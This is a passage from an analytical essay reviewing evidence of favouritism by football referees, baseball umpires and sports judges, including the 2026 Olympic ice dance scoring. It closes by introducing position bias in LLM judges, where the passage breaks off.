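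There was no such difference in wrongly awarded goals and penalties. One possible reason is that players from famous clubs anticipate the bias and dive more often in doubtful situations, which would hide the bias in the statistics. The clubs' current strength, measured partly by betting odds, had no effect once status was taken into account. That makes it less likely that referees were simply relying on a sensible expectation about which team would earn more penalties.

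This result contradicts the idea that favouritism disappears whenever an error can be proved. But an error that is clear on video may not have been clear on the field. Referees failed to give 620 of the 1,324 clearly deserved penalties (47%), compared with 184 of 10,916 deserved goals. If a small constant bias changes verdicts wherever the referee is uncertain, it should show up in denied penalties, even though a replay can expose them later. A referee who worried mainly about exposure should have been more careful with those calls.

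Bose and colleagues also found a home bias in denied penalties but none in decisions on goals, which fits this explanation. They found no status bias in wrongly awarded goals, which fits it less well because referees got those situations wrong 31% of the time. They excluded debatable decisions when measuring the bias, so we can't tell whether favouritism would have been even stronger in those.

The three German studies reach different conclusions about the home team:

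| Study | Seasons | Verdicts used | Home bias over goals and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dohmen | 1992/93 to 2003/04 | Disputable and wrong | In both |
| Bose and colleagues | 2000/01 to 2012/13 | Clearly wrong | In penalties only |
| Cohen and colleagues | 2009/10 to 2020/21 | Wrong by a panel's majority vote, and affecting the score | None, with goals and penalties combined |

Bose and colleagues think that home bias has declined over time, and the table is consistent with that. The differences in method could also matter, because combining goals with penalties may hide a bias that exists only in penalties. Dohmen's results also include disputable calls, where favouritism should be easiest to find.

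Counting errors, as Cohen and colleagues do, also fails to account for home teams attacking more, which gives referees more home goals and penalties to deny. About 70% of the clear errors in Bose and colleagues' data were denials of goals or penalties. In Cohen and colleagues' matches before VAR, home teams scored 25% more goals than visitors. If the opportunities for error rise in step with goals, a neutral referee should make about 9% more errors against the home team than against the visitors. German referees made slightly fewer. This is a rough calculation across two data sets, but it suggests the home bias in these decisions was small rather than zero.

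Close games in the NBA, the main North American basketball league, offer a comparison in which calls can be checked. In a 2022 study that Békés and colleagues discuss, Gong examined incorrect calls in the last two minutes of these games and found that referees did not favour the home team, with or without spectators.

### Empty stadiums and powerful clubs

The pandemic stadium closures are a better test of the crowd's influence than comparisons between stadiums, because they happened for reasons unrelated to football. According to Cohen and colleagues, studies by Bryson and colleagues, Scoppa, and Endrich and Gesche all found that home advantage shrank significantly in both results and referees' sanctions when matches were played without spectators. Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks found a similar change in cards and fouls when Italy closed stadiums to spectators in the 2006/07 season. The results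 on cards are fairly consistent, but none of these closures separates the crowd's effect on referees from its effect on players.

Békés and colleagues, however, found that the home team's advantage in added time did not change in empty stadiums. This is a serious problem for Garicano and colleagues' view that referees add time to please the crowd. A crowd may well influence cards without influencing added time. Spectators react to a particular tackle, and their reaction can change how the referee judges it, but a referee deciding how much time to add has no such single event to judge.

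Békés and colleagues suggest that the pressure comes from the host club. Its staff look after the referee for most of the day and sometimes give presents, and its star players and manager dispute decisions during the match. The bias was more than twice as large for the most successful third of clubs as for the rest. The weakest teams received no benefit when they hosted the strongest ones. Referees who favoured successful clubs did not get more matches in European competitions, so a hidden career reward seems unlikely.

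Earlier studies that linked favouritism to big crowds, or to crowds close to the field, may partly have been measuring the influence of successful clubs. These clubs have larger stadiums, and in Germany none of the top clubs has a running track between the crowd and the field.

The evidence for pressure from the host club is indirect, however. Békés and colleagues inferred it from a club's success and did not observe hospitality or arguments with the referee. Bose and colleagues found that the advantage of high-status clubs was generally no greater at home than away, which is hard to reconcile with hospitality as the cause, at least for goals and penalties. A referee who is impressed by famous clubs would favour them both at home and away. In both studies, the identity of the team mattered. Unlike a general home bias, a bias towards particular teams does not average out over a season.

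### VAR and the referee's share of home advantage

If biased decisions over goals and penalties explained much of home advantage, VAR should have reduced it. Abbate, Cross and Uhrig (2025) tested this in the top divisions of 16 countries between 2009 and 2019. The countries introduced VAR at different times, so the researchers could compare leagues with VAR to leagues still without it. Offsides and yellow cards decreased, but the effect on home advantage was negligible. The data end in 2019, so the pandemic's empty stadiums cannot have distorted the result.

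Gasparetto and Loktionov (2023), in *Does the Video Assistant Referee (VAR) mitigate*, compared cards and penalties, rather than results, in 2,279 Brazilian matches from three seasons before VAR and three seasons after. The home bias shrank but did not disappear. The later seasons were 2019 to 2021, so the pandemic may explain part of the reduction.

The German figures allow a rough estimate of how much referees contribute to home advantage. Before VAR, home teams outscored visitors by 0.31 goals per match. Errors over goals and penalties favoured the home team by a net 0.01 errors or so per match, and each was worth roughly one goal, so they account for about 3% of the advantage. Adjusting for home teams attacking more, as above, raises this to about 8%.

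Added time contributes much less. Dohmen estimates that the two teams combined score about 0.05 goals per minute of added time, so the 13 extra seconds, which apply only to matches with a one-goal margin, are worth about a hundredth of a goal. An earlier version of the five-league study, Békés, Borza and Fleck (2023), equates the 13 seconds with one point per team per season, which looks far too high. A team plays about seven home matches a season with a one-goal margin after 90 minutes. At Dohmen's rate, the extra seconds in all seven would produce less than a tenth of a goal, and a single late goal can change a team's total by at most two points.

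The measurable part of the referee's contribution is therefore probably below a tenth of home advantage. Yellow cards and ordinary free kicks could add to the referee's contribution, since a player with a yellow card has to tackle more carefully and a free kick near the goal is a chance to score, but these studies do not estimate what those decisions are worth in goals. The fall in Germany's home advantage from 0.34 to 0.13 goals suggests that crowds matter a great deal, but it combines their effects on referees and players, and it rests on only 395 matches.

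## What do baseball umpires do with borderline pitches?

Baseball researchers can check an umpire's call against the pitch's recorded location, which is easier than judging whether a football tackle deserved a card. By 2008, every Major League Baseball stadium had PITCHf/x, a camera system that records where each pitch crosses home plate. Pitches that cross at the same point should get the same call. If umpires call them strikes more often in some situations than in others, something besides location must be influencing the calls.

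A batter is out after three strikes and walks to first base after four balls. The count lists balls first, then strikes, so at 0-2 the batter has no balls and two strikes. The strike zone is as wide as home plate and reaches from just below the batter's knees to midway between the shoulders and the top of the trousers. The umpire judges only the pitches the batter doesn't swing at, a little over half of the total. *The psychophysics of home plate umpire calls* (Flannagan, Mills and Goldstone, 2024) reports that a fastball reaches the plate in about 450 milliseconds and is above it for about 10. Umpires still get 85% to 90% of ball and strike calls right.

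### Why the zone shrinks with two strikes

*What Does it Take to Call a Strike?* (Green and Daniels, 2014) analysed 1.03 million calls that 75 umpires made from 2009 to 2011. Umpires called strikes more than 99% of the time in the middle of the zone and less than 1% of the time far outside it, whatever the count. Near the edge, their calls depended heavily on the count. With two strikes on the batter, the chance of a strike call fell by as much as 19 percentage points at the corners of the zone. If umpires would otherwise have called a pitch a strike half the time, they called it a strike 31% of the time with two strikes and 58% of the time with three balls.

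Every umpire in the sample called a smaller strike zone when the batter had two strikes. The average umpire behaved as if a third strike required 64% certainty instead of 50%, and even the least affected umpire required 55%. Green and Daniels estimate that the biases they measured change about 1% of all calls. Almost once a game, a batter who should have struck out stays at bat and avoids the strikeout.

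One explanation is that umpires are reluctant to make the decisive call. With two strikes, another strike ends the batter's turn, and with three balls, another ball does. An umpire who would rather leave the outcome to the players would shrink the strike zone with two strikes and enlarge it with three balls. *Research* (Mooney, 2014), a Stanford article about the study, presented the result this way, as a sign that high stakes can sway a decision-maker.

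The other explanation is that the count is evidence of where the pitch went. With two strikes, pitchers tend to throw outside the zone and batters swing at anything close, so a pitch the batter lets pass is usually a ball. An umpire who can't tell should therefore call it a ball. Molyneux made this case in Baseball Prospectus, using pitch-tracking data from 2010 to 2015. The table shows his figures for eight of the twelve counts. The last column is an estimate of how accurate umpires would be if they always called pitches as they do at 0-0.

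| Count | Size of the zone umpires call (square feet, right-handed batters) | Called pitches that are truly strikes | Correct calls | Correct calls with the 0-0 zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-0 | 3.49 | 44% | 86% | 86% |
| 0-1 | 2.89 | 23% | 89% | 86% |
| 0-2 | 2.39 | 9% | 94% | 85% |
| 1-0 | 3.52 | 39% | 85% | 86% |
| 2-0 | 3.63 | 42% | 85% | 86% |
| 3-0 | 3.73 | 58% | 87% | 86% |
| 3-1 | 3.36 | 36% | 86% | 86% |
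| 3-2 | 2.97 | 20% | 89% | 86% |

A reluctance to decide the outcome would not produce the changes seen in the strike zone. The zone shrinks with one strike, when another strike would not end the batter's turn. The third ball enlarges the zone no more than the second does, even though after the third ball, one more would end the turn. At 3-1, when a ball would also end the turn, umpires call a slightly smaller zone than on the first pitch.

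Molyneux also considers the analyst John Walsh's suggestion that umpires sympathise with whoever is behind. The size of the zone in each count correlates with batters' prospects (0.81), but it correlates more strongly with the share of true strikes (0.95). With only twelve counts, that difference proves little by itself. A better argument against Walsh's suggestion is that an extra ball and an extra strike change the batter's prospects by about the same amount, but only the extra strike changes the zone much.

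The strongest evidence is about accuracy, because umpires who rely on correct expectations should make more correct calls. Molyneux estimates that applying the 0-0 zone in every count would lower overall accuracy from 87.5% to 85.8%, adding about 6,000 wrong calls a season. The estimate is approximate because it ignores how far pitches land from the edge of the zone in each count. Pitches at 0-2 may be further outside, and therefore easier to call, than those at 0-0.

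Green has since come to favour this explanation too. He told Knowledge at Wharton that umpires accept some bias in exchange for accuracy. A later paper by Green and Daniels, quoted in Gelman's *Chris Moore, Guy Molyneux, Etan Green, and David Daniels on Bayesian umpires* (2017), concludes that umpires combine expectations with what they see roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

In the original study, umpires had to call about 2% of pitches at once, because the catcher needed to know whether to try to throw out a runner. The two-strike effect was stronger on these calls, which Green and Daniels took as a sign of snap judgement rather than deliberation. This also fits an explanation based on expectations, because a hurried judgement is likely to be less precise, which should make an umpire rely more on expectations.

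Umpires don't seem to handle important calls badly in general. *The Dynamics of Inattention in the (Baseball) Field* (Archsmith, Heyes and colleagues, 2021) measured how much each of more than three million calls from 2008 to 2018 could affect the result of the game. When that measure rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a correct call rose by 0.61%, after allowing for how difficult the pitch was to judge. Scientific American's *Umpires Show Bias for Stars and Strikes* reports a seemingly opposite result from 2008 and 2009 data, in which umpires were least accurate late in tight games and when a strike would end the batter's turn. Part of the disagreement may come from which pitches are counted. In Molyneux's data, umpires at 0-2 correctly called only 63% of true strikes but 97% of balls, and balls were ten times as common.

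Flannagan and colleagues found that umpires became about a third more consistent at the edge of the zone between 2008 and 2015, a period in which the league began grading them with tracking data. If the count effects come from expectations, they should be proportional to the square of the umpire's error, and so should have fallen by more than 40%. The effect of a full count (3-2) did disappear by 2015, but most of the others hardly changed, which doesn't fit this explanation so well. Umpires may have kept adjusting for the count out of habit, even though they needed to less. Kapons and Kelly also report that umpires' calls show prior-biased inference, in which expectations affect how people interpret new evidence instead of simply being weighed against it. The count probably helps umpires to be accurate, but they may not use it in the best way.

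The count effect doesn't favour either team. In a comment under Gelman's post, Molyneux points out that both teams bat and pitch under the same shifting zone and know about it in advance. Researchers looking for favouritism still have to allow for the count effect, because a pitcher who often gets to two strikes will receive fewer strike calls on borderline pitches even from an umpire with no preference between the teams.

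### Pitchers of the umpire's own ethnicity

*Strike Three*, by Parsons, Sulaeman, Yates and Hamermesh, studies favouritism towards particular people by comparing umpires' calls for pitchers of their own ethnicity with their calls for other pitchers. The 2007 version covers 1.13 million called pitches from 2004 to 2006. The researchers classified umpires and pitchers as white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. They controlled for the count, the inning, the score and the identities of the pitcher, batter and umpire, but had no record of where each pitch went.

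In 2003, 11 of the league's 30 ballparks had QuesTec, an earlier camera system for evaluating umpires. The league considered an umpire's performance substandard if more than 10% of their calls differed from QuesTec's records. Umpires rotated around the country, so nearly all of them worked both with and without QuesTec.

| Pitches | Change in the chance of a strike call when umpire and pitcher match (percentage points) |
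|---|---|
| All | +0.27, not statistically significant |
| Ballparks without QuesTec | +0.63 |
| Ballparks with QuesTec | −0.35, not significant |
| Poorly attended games | +0.84 |
| Well-attended games | Slightly negative, not significant |
| Pitch could not end the batter's turn | +0.46 |
| Pitch could end the batter's turn | Slightly negative, not significant |

The published version added two more seasons, and the results were much the same. The umpire calls about 80 of the roughly 150 pitches a team throws in a game, so even 0.63 percentage points is only about half a call per team per game.

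In this study, the bias appears when little is at stake and few people are watching, the reverse of what Spanish football referees did with added time. Different motives may explain this. A referee who wants to please a crowd pleases it more by helping its team at a decisive moment. An umpire who feels more at ease with some pitchers than with others has no such reason to favor them more on important pitches, where a wrong call would attract more criticism.

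Parsons and Sulaeman acknowledge that they can't tell whether umpires were deliberately avoiding criticism or simply concentrating harder. Harder concentration is plausible because Archsmith and colleagues found that umpires made more accurate calls when more was at stake. The effect was less than half as large among the more experienced umpires, and close to zero among the 18 senior umpires who led crews. Experience may teach umpires to control their biases, or the league may promote those who were less biased to begin with.

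According to the published version by Parsons, Sulaeman and their colleagues, pitchers who expected bias seemed to respond by throwing pitches that left the umpire less to judge, such as fastballs over the plate. Location data from 2007 and 2008 also suggest that pitchers adapted, because those who matched the umpire threw to the edges of the zone more often in ballparks without QuesTec. A pitch over the middle is a safe strike if the batter doesn't swing, but it is easier to hit. If pitchers did adapt, part of the harm would appear as extra hits, and comparing strike calls would understate it.

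In the 2007 version, a team's estimated chance of winning at home was about four percentage points higher when its starting pitcher matched the umpire, although this estimate was only marginally significant. Turning one ball into a strike is worth about 0.1 to 0.14 runs, and a common rule of thumb is that ten extra runs bring one extra win. Changing half a call per game should therefore change the chance of winning by less than one percentage point. The four-point estimate is probably too high, because pitchers' responses would have to matter several times as much as the calls themselves to explain the rest.

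### How much of that finding survives

The 2007 data included 85 white, five Black and three Hispanic umpires, so the comparison depends heavily on the eight minority umpires.

Birnbaum (2010), in *Is There Racial Bias Among Umpires?*, rebuilt the data for poorly attended games and examined the original model's assumption that umpires of every group favour their own to the same degree. Under that assumption, bias produced 2,891 extra strikes among 539,198 called pitches, nearly all of them for white pitchers. But the data would look the same if white umpires had no bias and minority umpires had favoured minority pitchers on about a hundred pitches. The two accounts disagree about who benefits, and the data can't show which is right.

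Birnbaum's result lost statistical significance when he removed a single umpire, and the apparent bias almost disappeared when he removed three. His version was simpler than the original and did not adjust for the count or the score. He still accepts that there is some evidence of bias in poorly attended games and in ballparks without QuesTec, but he does not accept that anyone can say how large it is or which umpires are responsible.

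Longer samples did not confirm the finding. In a review of the research for Baseball Prospectus, Michael Wenz describes Hamrick and Rasp's study of more than 13 million pitches from 1989 to 2010. Hamrick and Rasp tested whether the combination of the umpire's race and the player's race mattered more in some situations, such as when QuesTec was present or the crowd was large, and found no significant effects in their full model. Hispanic umpires did call fewer strikes when QuesTec was present, whatever the pitcher's race. Such a difference between groups of umpires could look like racial favouritism in a simpler analysis.

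Tainsky, Mills and Winfree (2012) analyzed 8.3 million pitches from 1997 to 2008 in *Further Examination of Potential Discrimination Among MLB Umpires*. Pitchers who matched the umpire got more strikes, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for some pitchers throwing more strikes than others. The QuesTec result depended on how they did this. When they gave each pitcher a single typical strike rate, QuesTec made no significant difference to the bias. When they gave each pitcher separate rates for ballparks with and without QuesTec, the original result came back.

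There are reasons to prefer either method. Wenz points out that QuesTec plainly changed how people behaved and may have changed some pitchers more than others, which would justify two rates. But dividing the data further leaves very little in some groups, since Black umpires called only about 2,550 pitches by Black pitchers from 2004 to 2008. Even the racial classification of one umpire matters. The two research teams classified Laz Diaz differently, and he made about a tenth of all the calls by minority umpires.

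Studies that use the location of each pitch should be more reliable. Tainsky and colleagues found no sign in the 2007 and 2008 data that pitchers aimed differently when they matched the umpire. In a later comment on Wenz's review, Mills wrote that he had also compared calls while controlling for location, using data up to about 2011, and found no significant effect of matching. But by then the cameras that supplied the data also monitored every umpire. If monitoring suppresses the bias, a study of this period should find none, so these results can't refute a claim about unmonitored umpires.

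*Pitch Call Discrimination in Major League Baseball* (Tanji, 2022) does report a bias under full tracking. Tanji examined 1.13 million pitches that batters let pass from 2016 to 2018. When the umpire and pitcher were both from North America and the batter was not, the chance of a called strike was about 0.3 percentage points higher than the pitch's location warranted. Tanji found no strong evidence that players adjusted their behaviour.

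Tanji estimates that a regular batter gets about 38 extra strikes a year, which seems far too high. The sample has about 1,400 pitches per season for each of the nine places in the 30 teams' batting orders. Raising the chance of a called strike by 0.3 percentage points on all of them would add only about four strikes.

*Strike Three* still provides weak evidence that umpires in the mid-2000s slightly favoured pitchers of their own ethnicity when few people were checking. It does not establish an average effect across all pitches, and its finding about monitoring depends on a disputed statistical choice. The study is therefore a poor basis for claiming that graders in general show favouritism only when few people are checking.

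### Home pitchers

The evidence of home bias is firmer, because every umpire calls pitches for both the home and visiting teams in every game. Flannagan and colleagues analysed three million calls by 121 umpires from 2008 to 2015 and estimated the shape of each umpire's strike zone. The zone was about 0.2 inches wider and 0.2 inches taller when the home team was pitching.

The effect of home bias is tiny compared with that of the count. If the strike zone at 0-0 is about 24 inches wide and 21 inches tall, shrinking it to its 0-2 size means moving each edge inwards by about two inches. Home bias moves each edge outwards by about a tenth of an inch.

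Adding 0.2 inches each way makes a zone of that size just under 2% larger. A team's pitchers get about 25 called strikes a game, so the home team gains roughly half a strike per game if called pitches are about as dense at the edge as inside the zone. In the 2007 version of *Strike Three*, home pitchers were about 0.7 percentage points more likely to get a strike call, which also comes to about half a strike per game, although some of that could reflect more accurate pitching at home.

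Half a strike is worth about 0.06 runs, or a little over half a percentage point in the chance of winning. Home teams win about 54% of games, so this bias could account for perhaps a seventh of their advantage. That is a larger share than the measurable decisions of German football referees seem to explain. Most of baseball's home advantage must come from something other than ball and strike calls.

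The home bias stayed at about 0.2 inches throughout the period, even as umpires became a third more consistent. Flannagan and colleagues infer that the bias affects umpires' decisions rather than their perception of the ball, because a distortion of perception should have shrunk as perception improved. A shift of a tenth of an inch also has almost no effect on an umpire's accuracy score, so umpires trying to improve their scores have little reason to correct it.

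### Star pitchers

In *Seeing Stars*, Kim and King (2014) compared umpires' calls with the tracked locations of more than 700,000 pitches from 2008 and 2009. Umpires were more likely to call strikes on pitches outside the zone, and less likely to miss strikes inside it, for high-status pitchers. According to Columbia Business School's *All Star Pitchers Will Hate Instant Replay*, the difference was about 16% for All-Stars, the players chosen for the league's annual showcase game.

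In Molyneux's data, umpires wrongly call strikes on about 11% of pitches outside the zone, which would be about six per team per game. If the 16% increase applies to these pitches, a star would get about one extra strike over a full game, and somewhat less in practice because starting pitchers rarely finish the game. That would be a larger advantage than pitching at home.

Part of this favoritism towards famous pitchers may come from reasonable expectations. Stars with a reputation for accuracy benefited most, and an umpire who can't tell whether a pitch was a strike has some reason to believe that such a pitcher threw one. To separate respect for fame from a sensible guess, researchers would need to compare famous and unknown pitchers who are equally accurate, and check whether favoring the famous ones makes umpires' calls more or less accurate.

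## How does favouritism work where judges award the scores?

In gymnastics, figure skating and ski jumping, several judges score each performance, and their combined scores decide the ranking. LLM judges work more like these judges than like referees, because they often score one answer at a time, and developers average the scores over many questions or combine scores from several judges. In either setting, a biased grader can favour one side by slightly raising its score, without having to name the wrong winner.

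When the scores of n judges are averaged with equal weight, a judge who adds b to an athlete's score raises the average by b/n. If there are seven judges and one adds 0.35 points, the average rises by 0.05, which helps the athlete only against a rival who was less than 0.05 ahead. Margins can be very small. According to Science Norway, the ski jumper Halvor Egner Granerud lost a world title in December 2020 by 0.5 points, which is the smallest step between style marks in ski jumping.

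### Comparing judges who saw the same performance

Video can't settle how many points a skater's artistry deserves, so researchers compare each judge's scores with the rest of the panel's. Zitzewitz (2006) did this for ski jumping and figure skating in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, and found that judges gave athletes from their own country higher scores than the rest of the panel did. The athletes' quality can't explain the difference, because everyone on the panel scored the same performance.

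A judge who is generous to everybody would also score above the panel. Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle*, therefore separate the two. In its simplest form, their model is

score = c + μ + b + e.

Here c is the quality of the performance, estimated by the panel's median score, and μ is the judge's usual generosity. The bias b applies only to compatriots, and e is ordinary error. Suppose a judge gives a compatriot 9.2 when the median is 9.0, and usually scores other athletes 0.05 above the median. That performance gives an estimate of 0.15 for b, but separating b from e takes many performances.

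*National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) reviews 68 works on the subject. Of the 34 studies that tested whether judges favour compatriots, half did not account for how generous each judge was overall. The dozen most careful studies found such favouritism in figure skating, ski jumping, diving, dressage and several kinds of gymnastics. Where the studies allow a comparison, the bias is between 13% and 50% of the standard deviation of the judges' scores for the same performance.

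Suppose a single judge scores two equally good athletes, with independent errors, and favours one by half the standard deviation of those errors. The favoured athlete would come out ahead 64% of the time. On a panel of seven with only one biased judge, that would fall to 55%. Averaging the scores divides the bias by seven, but it also reduces the random error, so the bias keeps more of its influence than the division suggests.

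This assumes that the other judges ignore the biased one, but Zitzewitz found that they don't. In ski jumping, the other judges gave lower marks to an athlete who had a compatriot on the panel, apparently to offset the expected favour. In figure skating they gave higher marks, which Zitzewitz took as a sign that judges were trading votes, each favouring the other's athletes. The international federation appointed the ski jumping judges, while national federations picked the skating judges and had an interest in sending loyal ones.

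These reactions can also make a judge's distance from the rest of the panel a poor guide to the harm done. Suppose one of seven judges adds 0.2 points to an athlete's score. If the other six don't react, the panel's average rises by about 0.03. If they each add 0.05, the average rises by about 0.07, but the biased judge stands out by only 0.15 instead of 0.2. If they each subtract 0.05, the judge stands out by 0.25, but the athlete ends up slightly worse off than with no bias at all.

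It is uncertain how common such reactions are. Braeunig cites a study of dressage in which judges reinforced one another, as in skating. But a later study of ski jumping found that judges reinforced rather than offset one another, and only when there were no spectators. Another found that much of the evidence for either reaction weakened after accounting for home advantage.

### Gymnastics judges and the best athletes

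Heiniger and Mercier used about 106,000 marks from 21 international competitions, including the 2016 Olympics. Judges scored execution or artistry from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. Only 2% to 5% of the marks in each discipline went to athletes from the judge's own country, but that still amounted to 909 marks in men's artistic gymnastics.

Judges score better routines more precisely. Mercier and Heiniger (2018) found in *Judging the Judges* that in men's artistic gymnastics, the standard deviation of judges' ordinary error falls from 0.31 points for a routine worth 7.0 to 0.20 at 8.5 and 0.09 at 9.5. A likely reason is that judges differ mainly in which faults they notice, and a nearly perfect routine has few. Heiniger and Mercier therefore express favouritism as a multiple of the ordinary error for routines of the same quality.

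| Discipline | Bias towards compatriots, all gymnasts | Bias towards compatriots, top eight in finals |
|---|---|---|
| Men's artistic | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Women's artistic | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Aerobic | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Rhythmic | 0.34 | 0.30, not significant |
| Acrobatic | 0.04, not significant | 0.08, not significant |
| Trampoline | −0.05, not significant | 0.02, not significant |

For the best men, a bias of 0.68 is worth 0.06 to 0.15 points, or about one step on the scale. Some judges who often scored compatriots had a bias of around twice the ordinary error. Judges showed little sign of marking down their compatriots' closest rivals. In *Judging the judges*, Heiniger and Mercier (2021) later did find this in women's artistic and rhythmic gymnastics, but Braeunig puts the effect at only 5% to 7% of the spread in scores.

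Heiniger and Mercier recalculated the artistic gymnastics finals without compatriots' marks to see how the bias affected rankings. The single-apparatus finals hardly changed, because the federation keeps compatriots off those panels where it can. Compatriots' marks had raised one gymnast's score by 0.267 points, but that gymnast still finished last. In the all-around finals, where compatriots are harder to avoid, the ranking changed in 42% of cases and the medallists changed once. Removing any judge's marks would reorder some closely ranked gymnasts, so bias may not explain all of these changes.

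### A constant addition, or a favour saved for contenders?

Favouritism looks larger for finalists when it is measured against the ordinary error, and Heiniger and Mercier conclude that judges "bend the rules further when it counts". The difference in men's artistic gymnastics is a little more than two standard errors, so it is probably not just chance. But a judge who always added the same number of points would produce a similar pattern, because finalists tend to score higher and the ordinary error is smaller at higher scores. An extra 0.09 points is 0.45 of the ordinary error for a routine worth 8.5, 0.6 at 9.0 and 1.0 at 9.5. Heiniger and Mercier accept that the bias in points need not be higher for the best gymnasts.

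The results fit less well with the explanation that judges expect more of their compatriots. That bias would vary with the square of the judges' ordinary error, so as scores rose from 8.5 to 9.5 it would fall by about 80% in points and by more than half relative to that error. But in three disciplines, the relative bias was larger among finalists. This could be because judges expect even more of compatriots who reach finals.

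In men's artistic gymnastics, judges also favour compatriots who are not contenders. The top eight finalists make up a small part of the data, and judging by the standard errors, leaving them out would lower the estimate of favouritism only from 0.43 to about 0.41. The study can't show whether judges favour compatriots who perform badly, because it excluded routines with a median score below 7.0. Heiniger and Mercier assumed that no judge would risk an accusation of cheating for such routines. A test of whether judges favour only contenders would need to check that assumption.

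In other sports the evidence on stakes is mixed. Zitzewitz concluded that judges vary their bias with the stakes, the scrutiny and how subjective the scoring is. Braeunig reports that the ski jumping judges in Zitzewitz's study were more biased at prestigious competitions and decisive moments. Later accounts disagree about the skating judges. Heiniger and Mercier report that the skating judges' bias grew with the importance of the event, while Braeunig reports that it was lower at high-stakes events. A calculating judge could show more or less bias at important events, because there is more to gain but also more people are watching.

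Braeunig counts twelve studies that considered whether judges favour compatriots selectively, and eight reported at least some sign of it. Most of them compared two estimates without testing whether the difference could be due to chance. A study of ski jumping by Scholten and colleagues found no increase in bias on critical jumps. The clearest evidence of selective favouritism comes from surfing, where athletes compete in heats. Sampaio found that judges marked down a compatriot's opponents more when the compatriot was in danger of losing than when the compatriot was already winning. That study did not account for some judges being more generous overall than others.

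Researchers often assume that judges are also more biased where vaguer criteria give them more discretion. The evidence for this, too, consists mostly of differences that were not tested for statistical significance. Two studies, one of dressage and one of figure skating, found no significant difference in bias between the subjective and objective parts of the score.

These studies provide stronger evidence that judges slightly raise compatriots' scores in general than that they favour compatriots only in close contests. Some judges may add more when a place is at stake, but most of this research measures whether a competitor is in contention, which is not the same as being nearly tied.

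### Close rounds in boxing

A gymnastics judge who slightly prefers one routine can give it an extra tenth of a point. A boxing judge normally has to pick a winner for each round, and a narrow win usually counts as much as a clear one. Elite professional bouts usually have three judges, and each votes for the boxer who won more rounds on that judge's card.

Small preferences can add up quickly. Suppose two boxers each clearly win four rounds of a 12-round fight, and the other four rounds are too close to call. A judge could defend any scorecard from 8–4 for one boxer to 8–4 for the other.

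In *They were robbed!*, Baumann and Singleton (2024) modelled a bout between equally good boxers with one partisan judge and two fair ones. Each judge misreads a round 10% of the time. The partisan judge gains if the favoured boxer wins but is criticised for every round scored wrongly. The judge can help with the least criticism by awarding that boxer only seven rounds, since more would bring further criticism without changing the judge's vote. When each boxer had truly won six rounds, the favoured one won 47.0% of the simulated bouts and the opponent 11.2%, with the rest drawn. When the favoured boxer had truly won most of the rounds, the partisan judge made little difference.

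This is only a simulation, in which every round is equally easy to judge. Baumann and Singleton expect a real partisan judge to choose the favoured boxer's best rounds, but the simulation does not test this. Data on real judges would be more useful, but the only combat sport in Braeunig's review is Muay Thai. The Muay Thai study found a national bias but did not control for the colour of the fighters' clothing, which is known to influence judges.

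### The French judge at the 2026 Olympics

At the 2026 Winter Olympics, Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France beat Madison Chock and Evan Bates of the United States by 1.43 points to win the ice dance. In the free dance, the second of the two segments, the French judge Jezabel Dabouis put the French couple almost eight points ahead. The news agency AP reported that Chock and Bates would have won if her scores had not counted. The International Skating Union replied that a range of scores is normal and that it had full confidence in the judging.

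The International Skating Union has published the marks for the first segment, the rhythm dance (*Judges Details per Skater*, 2026), and for the free dance (*Judges Details per Skater*, 2026). Nine judges grade each element from −5 to +5 and give three marks, each out of ten, for the programme as a whole. The system drops the highest and lowest mark for each item and averages the other seven, according to Milano Cortina 2026's *Rassegna Risultati* (2026). The two couples' free dances had the same total base value, so only the judges' marks separated them.

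Adding up those marks confirms that the French judge gave the French couple 137.45 and the Americans 129.74. Her colleagues' margins ranged from 4.3 points in favour of France to 4.1 in favour of the United States. Five of the nine judges had the Americans ahead, as The Express Tribune (2026) also reported, though one had them ahead by only 0.02 points.

Dropping extreme marks did little to limit her influence. Of the 24 marks she gave the two couples, only one, for the Americans' presentation, was higher or lower than every colleague's. She gave the French couple the maximum grade for five elements, but other judges did the same each time. Together, though, her marks put her well outside the range of the other judges. A plain average of all nine judges' marks would have reduced the French lead in the free dance from 0.97 to 0.71 points.

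The table recalculates the result without certain judges, still dropping the highest and lowest remaining mark.

| Marks left out | Rhythm dance | Free dance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (official result) | France by 0.46 | France by 0.97 | France by 1.43 |
| French judge, free dance only | France by 0.46 | US by 0.09 | France by 0.37 |
| French judge, both segments | US by 0.44 | US by 0.09 | US by 0.53 |
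| French judge in both segments, American judge in the free dance | US by 0.44 | France by 0.71 | France by 0.27 |

The AP's claim is correct if "not at all" includes the rhythm dance. But the American judge in the free dance gave Chock and Bates 137.67 and had the widest margin in their favour. A poster in the Golden Skate forum thread *2026 Olympics* identified the judge by that score. Leaving out that judge's free-dance marks as well would return the gold medal to France, so the winner of this close contest depends on which judges' marks are excluded.

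The French judge's other scores give some grounds for suspicion. In the free dance she scored both French couples almost two points above their official scores, the Americans 4.9 points below theirs, and the Canadian bronze medallists 5.2 below. Most of her margin therefore came from low marks for the Americans, and she also gave low marks to the couples who finished fourth, fifth and sixth. A judge who wanted to help the French couple might well mark this way.

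A judge who sincerely preferred the French couples' style might have given similar scores. Braeunig describes how judges and athletes from one country learn the same ideas about what good skating looks like. The judge also scored one foreign couple generously, placing the Lithuanians, who finished seventh, 2.8 points above their official result. One competition can't show whether taste, favouritism or chance explains her scores. The case became news because her margin was so large and the result so close, and among many panels some judge will stand out without being biased. A better test would compare her marks for French and foreign couples with those of her colleagues over many competitions.

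Scores may show no clear sign of favouritism, even when a judge has said she was pressured into it. The Christian Science Monitor's *How biases can help with decisions* recounts that after the 2002 Olympic pairs skating event, the French judge Marie-Reine Le Gougne said her federation had pressured her to favour the Russian pair. The Canadian runners-up also received gold medals. Le Gougne later withdrew the admission, and according to Braeunig, statistical analyses of the scores have found no direct evidence of misconduct by her.

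## Do AI graders show more bias when two answers are nearly equal?

Position bias is the clearest test of whether AI graders are easier to sway in close cases. Swapping the order of two answers doesn't change their quality, so if an LLM judge then picks a different winner, the cause must be order or chance.

### Position bias and the quality gap

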